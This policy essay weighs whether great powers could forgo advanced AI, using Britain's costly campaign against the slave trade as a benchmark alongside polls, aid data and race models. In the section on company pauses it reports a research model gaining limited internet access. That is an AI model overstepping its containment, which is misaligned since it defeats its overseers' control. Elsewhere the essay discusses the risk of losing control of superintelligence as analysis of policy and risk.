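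In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The number of targets shows that AI can make a strong military much faster, but not that the strikes were well chosen or that AI would decide a war between equally strong militaries.

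Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time, while the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

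If the Pentagon will not accept two limits on how it uses AI, it is unlikely to give up more capable systems voluntarily. But the dispute was also about whether a private company should be able to set those limits. The government might accept restrictions in a treaty that it would reject from a supplier, particularly if the treaty also bound China.

### A leader, a close rival and a verified agreement

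The security term depends heavily on who else is building AI and how far along they are. Suppose giving up advanced AI would cost a state 5 percent of its income a year, and falling under a rival's military domination would be as bad as losing another 30 percent. The table shows how valuable restraint would have to be under different conditions. The added chances of domination are illustrative assumptions, not forecasts.

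| Situation | Added chance of domination | Security loss, S | Restraint must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear leader, rivals far behind | 5 points | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| Close rival, no agreement | 50 points | 15% | 20% |
| Close rival, inspectors stop half of all cheating | 25 points | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Close rival, inspectors stop nine tenths | 5 points | 1.5% | 6.5% |

The agreement rows rest on the pessimistic assumption that the rival will always try to cheat. Even so, very good inspection would put two close rivals in the same position as a clear leader. The inspectors would have to find violations early enough for the other side to respond, which means before a secret project had succeeded.

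Britain was the clear leader at sea in 1815, and it kept its fleet when it gave up the slave trade. A country that leads in AI would be giving up the technology in which it leads. It could pause safely only until its rivals caught up, and the American lead looks short. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. American companies have stronger unreleased systems, so their real lead may be longer, but it is very unlikely to last for decades as Britain's did.

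Forgoing AI's economic gains could also make a country less secure. If AI raised a rival's growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, a country that started with the same income but gave up AI would have less than half the rival's income after ten years. If the cautious forecasts are right, it would still have more than 99 percent of the rival's income. So a state that expects explosive growth has the most to fear from giving up AI alone, even if it could accept slower growth for itself.

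Restraint by one country may also achieve little. If the danger is that superintelligence kills everyone, a country that stops alone mainly leaves someone else to build it, so V is small just when S is large. Britain had a similar problem when slavers under other flags replaced its own ships, but it had at least stopped Britons from taking part in what it thought was a crime. A verified agreement would lower S and raise V, because each country's restraint would be more likely to prevent the disaster.

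*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that states would have no reason to race if they understood the threat. On this view, the builder of a superintelligence dies along with everyone else, so a state that forgoes it gives up no military advantage and S disappears. The supplement suggests that people who expect countries to defect are imagining a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

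Under Jones's assumptions in the previous section, with γ at 2, a 5 percent risk of extinction was slightly too high to accept in exchange for 10 percent growth. But a government that fears domination by a rival might accept more risk than a society that cares only about income and survival. Governments would therefore need to agree roughly on how dangerous AI is, and a leader who estimates the risk at 1 percent could still want to race.

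The supplement says that some leaders may not be persuaded, and calls for a ban with monitoring and, if necessary, military force. It cites the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. In that strike, as in Britain's action against Brazil in 1850, a very strong state used force against a much weaker one. If the United States and China both supported a ban, they could probably put similar pressure on most other countries. If either refused, trying to enforce the ban against it would risk a war between nuclear powers, a much greater danger than the one that made Britain give way to the United States in 1858.

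## What governments and publics have accepted as the price of restraint

Kaufmann and Pape compare Britain's campaign with foreign aid, which they consider its nearest modern equivalent. By their figures, rich countries as a group gave an average of 0.23 percent of national product in untied aid from 1975 to 1996, and Norway gave about 0.81 percent. Including tied aid raises these averages to 0.33 and 1.00 percent. They estimate that Britain lost, as a share of national product, nearly eight times what the average donor gave in untied aid and a little over twice what Norway gave.

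The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compiles the aid figures. Its *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) reports that donors gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26 percent of their combined national income, down from 0.34 percent in 2024, and that this was the largest annual fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent, which accounted for three quarters of the drop, and Britain cut its own by 10.8 percent. Norway gave slightly more than the year before, at 1.03 percent of its national income.

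The new figures are not directly comparable with the old ones. They include tied aid, and 13 percent of the total was spent on refugees living in the donor countries. The OECD also changed how it counts loans in 2018, which raises Norway's 2025 figure by about a tenth, from about 0.94 percent under the old method.

Norway may have borne nearly as heavy a burden as Britain. If Britain's real loss was between half a percent and one percent of income, as argued earlier, Norway's aid is about as large a share. The aid also appears in a public budget, so Norwegians can see it more easily than Britons could see most of their loss. But Norway did not have to close an industry or risk a war.

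Governments can also cut aid quickly, even when their economies are growing. Aid rose by 4 percent in 2020 while GDP was falling, then fell by 23 percent in 2025 while GDP grew by 1.7 percent.

### Technologies that countries turned down

*Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The group wants to know when such concerns can overcome large incentives. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

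Two of the studies, both from AI Impacts, are titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). The one on nuclear power estimates that some countries forgo billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and accept thousands or tens of thousands of deaths, by not using it. The United States uses 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity each year. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the study, supposes that a fifth of this came from new nuclear plants instead of coal, and that different regulation would make nuclear power $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour. This would save $16 billion a year.

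The $20 saving is uncertain. One of Heninger's sources thinks nuclear power could cost as little as $30 per megawatt-hour, against $50 for coal. His other method starts from an American cost of $150 and assumes that construction becomes four times cheaper, as in South Korea, which gives $60. That is less than coal on the same source's figures, but about the same as natural gas. If nuclear plants had replaced gas, there would have been almost no saving.

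The deaths outweigh the lost savings on electricity. Heninger uses estimates of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour (a million megawatt-hours) for coal, mostly from air pollution, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. Replacing coal with nuclear power would therefore save about 20,000 lives a year, and replacing gas about 2,000. At the regulators' value of $10 million a life, 20,000 deaths are valued at $200 billion, more than twelve times the saving on electricity. This figure is also rough, because it applies one death rate to every coal plant, clean or dirty.

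Germany is a better test because it closed reactors that were already running. Heninger cites a paper by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, who found that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 deaths a year. The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was $0.2 billion.

The Italian figure of €1.8 billion a year comes from a government that wanted to build new reactors. In 2008 that government said giving up nuclear power had cost Italy more than €50 billion. In a 2011 referendum, soon after the Fukushima accident, 94 percent of voters rejected its plan.

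Geoengineering has a much higher but much less certain estimated value. AI Impacts estimates that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The benefit comes from avoiding most of the climate damage that the world would otherwise suffer, so it depends on how much the planet warms, how much harm that does, and whether the method works. Nobody has tested it outdoors. Scientists have tried to run two such experiments since 2010, but neither went ahead.

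No government has turned down trillions of dollars, because none could have collected that much. AI Impacts thinks a large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year, at most one percent of the global benefit. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes this uncertainty about who would capture the gains as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI Impacts expects the gains from AI to be easier to capture than those from nuclear power or geoengineering, which would make AI harder to turn down.

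The vaccine case suggests why institutions sometimes refuse very large gains. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, and AI Impacts estimates that not doing so lost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and at least 100,000 lives. But people blame an ethics board if a volunteer dies, but not for the deaths an earlier vaccine would have prevented. An AI regulator might be cautious for the same reason, since patients would not know which cures they had missed.

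None of these is clearly a costly international moral action. Germans and Italians acted partly out of fear of accidents in their own countries, and geoengineering might harm the country that tried it. Those motives are closer to the case for AI restraint than the abolitionists' motives were.

### The pandemic

Countries gave up far more income during the Covid-19 pandemic, mainly to protect their own people. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jones attributes the American loss of about 4 percent of GDP to lockdowns and other public health measures. But governments did not choose all of this loss, because many people would have stayed home without being told to.

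The loss was also brief. According to the OECD's aid report, GDP fell by 4.1 percent in 2020, then grew by 6.27 percent in 2021 and 3.27 percent in 2022. If GDP would otherwise have grown by 1.75 percent a year, the shortfall was 5.7 percent in 2020, 1.6 percent in 2021 and almost nothing in 2022. These shortfalls total about 7 percent of one year's income, while Britain's loss, on Kaufmann and Pape's figures, was more than a full year's income.

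The next table shows the cost of each case as a share of national income. The figures assume a value of $10 million per death and an annual GDP of $26 trillion for the United States and $4 trillion for Germany.

| Case | Yearly cost in money | With deaths and climate damage |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Kaufmann and Pape's total | 1.78% | |
| Britain, more defensible range | 0.5–1% | |
| Norway's aid, 2025 | 1.03% | |
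| All donors' aid, 2025 | 0.26% | |
| US without extra nuclear power, coal used instead | 0.06% | 0.95% |
| US without extra nuclear power, gas used instead | about 0 | 0.15% |
| Germany, closing half its reactors | 0.04% | 0.36% |
| Pandemic, 2020 only | 5.7% | |

Turning down nuclear power cost far less money than Britain's campaign. If deaths are included, the United States may have lost about as much as Britain did, but few Americans would recognise this as a loss they agreed to accept. The pandemic is better evidence that people will knowingly accept a large loss, though they could see others dying and expected the restrictions to end. A lasting ban on AI would need public support without either of these conditions.

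### What people say they would give up to slow AI

Most polls on AI ask whether people want restraint but don't mention what it would cost. In September 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including 54 percent of Republicans, said AI was developing too fast, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In *AI Principles* (2026), a February survey of likely voters, 69 percent supported prohibiting superintelligence on the same terms as the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, and 9 percent disagreed. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all.

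Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked likely voters to choose between two policies at a time. They preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe, to no regulation by 63 percent to 17. But they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21. Many people who support a ban would apparently accept rules that let development continue.

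Other pollsters do mention a downside, usually slower progress. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey in which 80 percent wanted to keep safety and data security rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred faster development.

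Most American voters still prefer caution when the possible loss is more serious, such as falling behind China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters in a Fox News poll favoured a careful approach, while 2 in 10 wanted rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. But in an earlier survey by the same firm, a majority also wanted the United States to keep that lead.

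Some people become more supportive of rapid AI development when they hear about China. In a 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent, after respondents considered the threat of Chinese leadership, but half still wanted limits.

There is less evidence from other countries. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between hypothetical sets of rules that differed in their goal, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation. This preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and too weak to be statistically significant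 in China.

Two of their findings are less encouraging for a treaty. People with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs, who probably have more influence on policy, cared less about putting safety first. Chinese respondents preferred national to international rules and Americans had no clear preference, although any agreement would depend most on those two countries.

All these costs are vague, and respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster they accept slower progress. American GDP is about $86,000 a person, so a loss as large as Kaufmann and Pape's estimate would be about $1,550 a person each year, or $3,900 for a household of average size. None of the pollsters asked whether people would pay that much to stop superintelligence.

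RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which only 12 percent supported a data centre if it would raise monthly energy prices by $50. The $50 is a cost of building AI rather than of stopping it, but the result suggests that support for restraint could also shrink if it came with a monthly bill. In *Views of AI and Data Centers*, Navigator Research tested replies to the claim that data centres bring growth, jobs and an edge over China. A call to slow or stop construction had a net score of only 4 points, compared with 44 for a call to build with protections for consumers and the environment.

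### The price of giving up today's AI

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a hypothetical payment, set at random between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, they estimated that in March 2026 the median user would want about $11 and the average user $124.50. The average is much higher because a minority value the tools highly, and 12 percent refused even $500. People might behave differently if they were offered real money.

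Across 115 million American users, the total is $172 billion a year, or roughly 0.5 percent of GDP. This measures how much people value chatbots, which they mostly use for free, so it is not a loss of GDP. But it suggests that taking away even existing chatbots would be a noticeable sacrifice, about the size of the lower estimates for Britain.

The price is rising quickly. The median was about 50 cents in a small survey in December 2024 and $3.40 in July 2025. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that the most visible losses from restraint will grow as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to depend on AI. It recommends letting people keep using existing systems. A cap that allowed this would leave users the full $172 billion, and they might not much miss better models they had never tried. This is an argument for restricting AI early, before people depend on the systems a cap would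 forbid.

### What companies have given up

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. When training resumed, the models no longer had live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company had announced a two-week pause of some training in August.

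These pauses cost the country very little. Even if every American developer had stopped for the same eleven days while AI was adding a full percentage point to annual growth, national income would have been only about 0.03 percent lower. A pause by one company costs even less, because customers can use its rivals. OpenAI was also fixing a fault in its own containment, much as a factory stops its machines after an accident.

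In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and the organisers of the November statement calling the company unsafe criticise it for this, according to The Next Web. But in April, the AI Policy Institute notes, it gave only a vetted group of defensive partners access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave up some sales by doing this but kept developing better models.

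Leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI models have called for more restraint than they have practiced alone. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that they are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A slowdown that applied to every company would cost each one much less than stopping by itself, because its rivals could not take its customers.

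### What governments have said

Governments have so far agreed mainly to study and discuss the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lists the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and a 2024 agreement by eleven countries and the European Union to form a network of AI safety institutes, but neither required anyone to build less AI.

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Although the journal is official, its warning does not commit the government to slowing down.

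The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI for safety, and Lundgren and Tallberg think its approach comes closest to what the public wants. Following its rules costs companies money, but its leaders also want more AI. According to Xinhua, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe planned to build seven large AI computing centres for about €30 billion and needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological independence.

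Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has argued against slowing AI because China might gain an advantage. NextShark's *Americans rely on AI but overwhelmingly want government regulation, survey finds* noted in 2026 that Congress had not yet passed a nationwide law regulating AI and Vice President Vance had warned against "excessive regulation".

The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, nevertheless asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, *The New York Times* reported in early December 2026. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause. The request covered one narrow field, in which new discoveries could expose the government's own secrets.

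## Does the British case show that states could forgo advanced AI?

Taken together, the British history and the AI forecasts suggest an argument in six steps:

1. Britain bore a large net cost for sixty years to end the slave trade.
2. It did so for a moral aim.
3. So a great power can forgo large gains for such an aim.
4. Forgoing advanced AI would be a sacrifice of the same kind.
5. The sacrifice would be small enough for a state to accept.
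6. So states might forgo advanced AI.

The net cost was probably smaller than 1.8 percent of income a year, because Kaufmann and Pape seem to have counted lost trade rather than lost income. That weakens the first step but doesn't refute it. Even half a percent a year for sixty years adds up to 30 percent of one year's income, which is a lot to give up mainly for foreigners.

A committed minority thought slavery a sin and got the state to pay for ending the slave trade. Without their moral conviction, ministers would have faced no petitions and no bloc of antislavery voters, but many other politicians went along for reasons of their own. This is useful to campaigners for AI restraint because it means they need allies rather than a converted majority.

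### Three readings of the benchmark

Getting from Britain to great powers in general is harder, and it depends on what people take the British figure to prove.

People who cite Britain may only mean that such a sacrifice is possible. One case is enough to show that, even one that Kaufmann and Pape picked for being extreme. Britain refutes the claim that states never give up a noticeable share of their income for other people's benefit. But it shows only that a loss about the size of Britain's is possible for a state that ruled the sea and whose slave owners had few votes in Parliament.

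Even if Britain's 1.8 percent is the highest cost on record, it does not establish a ceiling on what a state would pay. The record is short, and Britain never had to decide whether to pay 5 percent for the same result. Kaufmann and Pape also allow that the American and French decisions to end slavery may have cost as much as Britain's campaign. The best evidence for a ceiling is that Britain never tried to give up slave-grown cotton, but Parliament never voted on whether to do so.

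The figure could also be one point on an unknown curve that shows, for each level of cost, the share of states that would pay it for a moral aim. To place Britain on the curve, we would need to know how many states faced a similar choice and refused. Kaufmann and Pape mention eight countries that took part in the Atlantic trade: Britain, the United States, France, Spain, Portugal, Brazil, the Netherlands and Sweden. The Swedes and the Dutch left it in 1814 and 1815, but only Britain spent decades making the others stop. That gives a share of one in eight, which is very rough because the eight differed in wealth and naval power and influenced one another. Including governments that considered an expensive moral action and decided against it would lower the share.

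For technology, a list of well-known cases may have the opposite bias and make restraint look rarer than it is. People remember the weapons that states built, but a project that a ministry quietly dropped may be recorded only in an archive.

A single extreme case supports the first reading well but doesn't support the second. It supports the third only weakly, by showing that willingness is above zero at a cost of around 1 percent. It can't show how quickly willingness falls as the cost rises, which matters most for AI.

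### Gains that have no substitute

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that people can delay or regulate a technology that brings quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, but cannot forgo it. In their account, countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did nearly the same job for nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. The three don't count human cloning as an exception, because cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country an advantage. All three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in people believing their argument.

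The British record fits their rule rather well. Merchants who left the slave trade could carry other goods, and India and Mauritius could supply sugar. Cotton had no good replacement, and Britain kept buying it. Barnett and colleagues also note that Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The British government therefore failed to contain a technology during the same decades in which it eventually ended the slave trade. Part of the reason must be that designs are much easier to hide than ships full of captives.

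Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the theory is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say of any abandoned technology that it can't have been decisive. This is a fair complaint about how they treat cloning. But a state could disprove the theory by giving up a quick, overwhelming advantage that it couldn't get another way. Nuclear weapons are mixed evidence. Most countries that could build them have not, and several abandoned their programmes. But many of those countries had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and no leading power has given up its weapons. For the United States and China, the countries whose restraint matters most, the record favours the sceptics.

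Drago's better argument about substitutes is that governments can help create them. Renewable energy was once far too expensive to replace fossil fuels, but subsidies supported it until it could compete. AI that helps people do their jobs might likewise become a substitute for AI that replaces them. Barnett and colleagues expect full replacement to win in the long run because it doesn't need human involvement. The abolitionists also hoped for a competitive substitute, in their case free workers who could grow sugar as cheaply as slaves, but free labour turned out to be more expensive. A substitute for superintelligence would probably also be worse in some respects, so restraint would still cost something, though perhaps much less.

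### How giving up AI differs from giving up slaves

Britain gave up trades that already employed ships and crews, while most of the gains from advanced AI lie in the future. This should make AI easier to forgo, since people usually mind losing what they have more than missing something they never had. But future gains have no fixed size, which could make AI harder to forgo. Defenders of the slave trade could count the ships and sailors it employed, while AI companies can promise cures for any disease.

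A government will also interrupt a valuable AI product that people already use when it sees a threat to national security. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) reports that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and that the company had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos. Anthropic has since released newer models to the public. But the aim of the export controls was to keep a powerful tool away from foreigners, which is compatible with wanting more powerful AI at home.

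The two cases also differ in who is harmed. The slave trade harmed Africans, and most Britons would have been just as safe if it had continued. If advanced AI is as dangerous as its critics fear, it endangers people everywhere, including in countries that refuse to build it. A state that gave up AI to protect its own citizens would not be taking a costly international moral action by Kaufmann and Pape's definition, so the fourth step of the argument is false as it stands.

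Britain paid mainly to help strangers, while states that gave up advanced AI would be protecting themselves. This difference supports the conclusion that states could forgo it, because people usually pay more to protect themselves than to help strangers. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers. The British case also involved some self-protection, since many Dissenters feared divine punishment and thought they were protecting their country as well as the slaves.

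Self-protection has also attracted supporters whom the abolitionists lacked. In 1790 senior naval officers testified in favour of the slave trade. Miotti notes that the people who called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025 included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser. A former British defence secretary also argues for a ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank. All three have left office, however, and no longer have to answer for falling behind a rival.

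The people who decide may also be less afraid than the public. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs are among the people so tolerant of risk that they would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction for 10 percent growth.

A state that gave up advanced AI alone would also achieve less than Britain did by leaving the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape say the trade continued "almost unabated" after 1807, yet their own figures show a fall of about a third, from 771,000 people in the 1790s to an average of 525,000 a decade between 1811 and 1850. British ships had carried about half of the earlier total. If nobody had replaced them, the trade would have dropped to roughly 370,000, so foreign slavers seem to have taken over about two fifths of the British trade. Some of the fall had other causes, such as the Haitian Revolution and the American ban on imports, but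 Britain's withdrawal probably spared many people even before the treaties and patrols began to work.

Whether one country's restraint would make the world safer from AI depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose two countries are each building superintelligence, and each has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe through its own carelessness. The total risk is 19 percent, and it falls to 10 percent if one country stops. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that nobody can control superintelligence, however careful they are. Then the risk is 10 percent whether one country builds it or both do, and one country stopping would only gain time. Scher and colleagues lean towards this second view. They think superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so preventing it requires global enforcement.

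An agreement to restrain AI would also lack the national pride that helped Britain persist alone. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that when several countries share a moral project, each begins to question whether it is contributing more than its share, and contributions fall as a result. An AI treaty would invite constant arguments about who was giving up more, especially if one country had been ahead when it signed.

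Finally, Britain's costs came in steps, and at each step abolitionists could say that the next would cost little, whereas AI companies and their investors advertise the returns in advance. But the planters and their allies also advertised what Britain stood to lose, and Parliament overruled them. And forecasts for AI disagree so widely that voters have no agreed estimate of what forgoing it would cost.

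AI restraint could also come in steps. *The Closing Window* describes a plan in which governments would track the production of AI chips, move large clusters of them into monitored data centres and ban training above a set amount of computing power. If catastrophically dangerous systems already existed, inspectors would also have to monitor what people used the chips for, which would be more intrusive. A government could agree now to measures that would cost the economy very little, such as chip tracking, without deciding on the costlier ones.

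Limiting AI step by step may take too long. Britain had sixty years to correct several wrong forecasts, but a country that waits to see whether weak limits on AI are working might not get the chance to tighten them.

### If Parliament had seen the whole bill in 1807

Suppose that in February 1807 MPs had received an accurate forecast of the next sixty years. It would have shown that other countries would not follow Britain's example, and that banning the slave trade would not end slavery, so Parliament would have to pay the slave owners too. About 5,000 Britons would die, mostly of disease, and the total cost would be between 30 and 107 percent of a year's national income.

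Parliament would probably not have agreed to all of this at once. The most committed abolitionists would have voted for it anyway, but the conservatives they relied on wanted a cheap concession. The forecast would also have confirmed the planters' main argument, that foreigners would take over the business. MPs might have passed a ban that lapsed if other countries kept trading, or postponed the question again, as they had in the 1790s.

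An honest forecast would also have included the campaign's success. MPs in 1807 were guessing about the benefit as well as the cost, and some might have paid more for a certain result than for an uncertain one. I doubt this would have been enough to get the full programme approved, but it makes the answer less obvious.

The costs Britons could see are a better guide to what they would knowingly accept. Parliament expected emancipation to require extra taxes of roughly 0.6 percent of national income for ten years. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the duties on foreign sugar cost consumers about 1.5 percent of early-1830s national income each year, while Lord George Bentinck's estimate was about 0.6 percent. Planters also wanted that protection, and Parliament withdrew it after eleven years. So there is evidence that Britons knowingly accepted a visible cost of perhaps 0.6 to 1.5 percent of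 national income a year for about a decade, much less than sixty years.

An economic sacrifice as large as Britain's would cover the cost of a short pause in AI development or a mild cap on it. It would also cover a complete ban if the cautious growth forecasts are right, although those forecasts mostly describe tools like today's.

### If sugar had been 40 percent of national income

If West Indian sugar had been worth 40 percent of Britain's national income instead of about 4, and the losses had grown in proportion, the sugar losses in Kaufmann and Pape's table would have risen from about 1 percent of income a year to about 11.

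The politics would have changed even more than the arithmetic. Ten times as many firm supporters would have given the planters 200 to 360 of the 658 MPs, a majority at the upper end. Political influence doesn't rise in exact proportion to wealth, but landowners, bankers and whole manufacturing towns would have depended on slavery. Abolition would no longer have been a safe reform for the ruling class to concede. The closest real case is the American South, where ending slavery took a war.

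If AI added even one percentage point to annual growth for sixty years, a ban would cost an average of about 25 percent of potential income over that period, and far more under forecasts of explosive growth. Britain would almost certainly not have abolished the slave trade by an ordinary vote if the loss had been that large, and this is the main objection to the idea that states could bear the cost of forgoing AI. A state might still accept a cap that kept much of the gain, or a ban it thought necessary for survival, but the British case is no evidence that states would make so large a sacrifice.

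In one respect, the thought experiment makes AI restraint look harder than it is. The imagined Britain already gets two fifths of its income from sugar, whereas advanced AI has not yet delivered its largest gains. A closer comparison is the 1640s, when English planters in Barbados were just starting to grow sugar. Banning slave-grown sugar then would have cost almost nothing in current income, though a great deal in later growth. But there was no movement against slavery to demand a ban until more than a century later.

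A similar problem could arise with AI, because the harm is hardest to demonstrate when restraint costs the least. Campaigners today have an advantage over anyone who objected to slavery in the 1640s, because many people already believe the danger is real. But campaigners today also have much less time before the industry becomes too large to restrict.

### If the slave trade had given France the sea

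Defenders of the slave trade said it trained sailors for the navy. Suppose this training had been so important that, if Britain had left the trade and France had not, France would have controlled the Atlantic within ten years.

Parliament would have had good reason to refuse, and it is hard to imagine a British government giving Napoleon control of the sea for the sake of Africans. In the terms of the security inequality, the expected loss from defeat in a war would have been far larger than the loss of trade. The actual timing supports this, since Parliament passed the ban only after Trafalgar, although fear of revolution at home had also held back earlier bills.

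If the slave trade had also been a source of naval power, Britain would have had other choices besides abstaining and competing. It was already at war with France, so it could have tried to destroy the French slave trade by force. After the peace, it could have demanded that France stop too. But in the real negotiations of 1814–15, Britain won few useful concessions, even though it had just helped to defeat France, and France would have resisted harder if its naval power had been at stake.

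If both governments had also believed that the slave trade would eventually destroy both France and Britain, whichever of them carried it on, France would have had its own reason to stop. Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, sees superintelligence as this kind of threat.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models this idea as a game between two states that can each race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and losing control of superintelligence is a loss of C for both. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of losing control. Suppose the two states are equally capable and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, and the winner takes everything. The paper's equations then imply that each should pause if the other does, as long as C is at least 1.6. If the other races, pausing is the better choice only when C is at least 8.9. Between those values, both states would rather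 pause together than race, but neither wants to pause alone.

The model also includes a case that resembles Britain after 1807, in which a leader far ahead of its rival may find it worthwhile to pause while the laggard races to catch up. Cuba and Brazil similarly expanded their sugar production after Britain held back its own sugar colonies.

However, these thresholds are too favourable to a ban, because in this model, when both states pause, one of them still wins in the end, with no risk of disaster. That describes careful development better than a lasting ban, under which neither state gets superintelligence. Suppose instead that a ban is worth 0 to both states and that a state that breaks it is sure to win the race. That state then has an 85 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 15 percent chance of losing C, so it does better by keeping the ban only if C is greater than 0.85 divided by 0.15,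 or about 5.7. If the rival is racing anyway, stopping alone is never better, however terrible the disaster, because in this model the risk is 15 percent whether one state races or two.

A government that expected extinction could easily put C above 5.7, so two frightened governments might both keep to a ban. But if they put the risk of disaster at 1 percent instead of 15, C would have to be above 99. Scher and colleagues judged that the American and Chinese governments were not worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to halt AI development.

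Even if two governments were both worried about advanced AI, each would want to check that the other was forgoing it. *From Slaves to Synths?* warns that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or offshore. Slave captains similarly evaded bans by sailing under other countries' flags.

AI inspectors would start with some advantages. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A few governments could therefore control most of the supply of these chips, much as the British navy could watch a limited stretch of the African coast. The largest data centres use as much power as a small city, and Miotti notes that researchers have used free satellite images to map the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

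This advantage may not last. Scher and colleagues report that the computing needed to train an AI system to a given level has been falling by two-thirds a year. At that rate, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need about 400 five years from now, even if chips did not improve. Their proposed agreement would also restrict the research behind these gains, but that research would be harder to inspect than chips or data centres.
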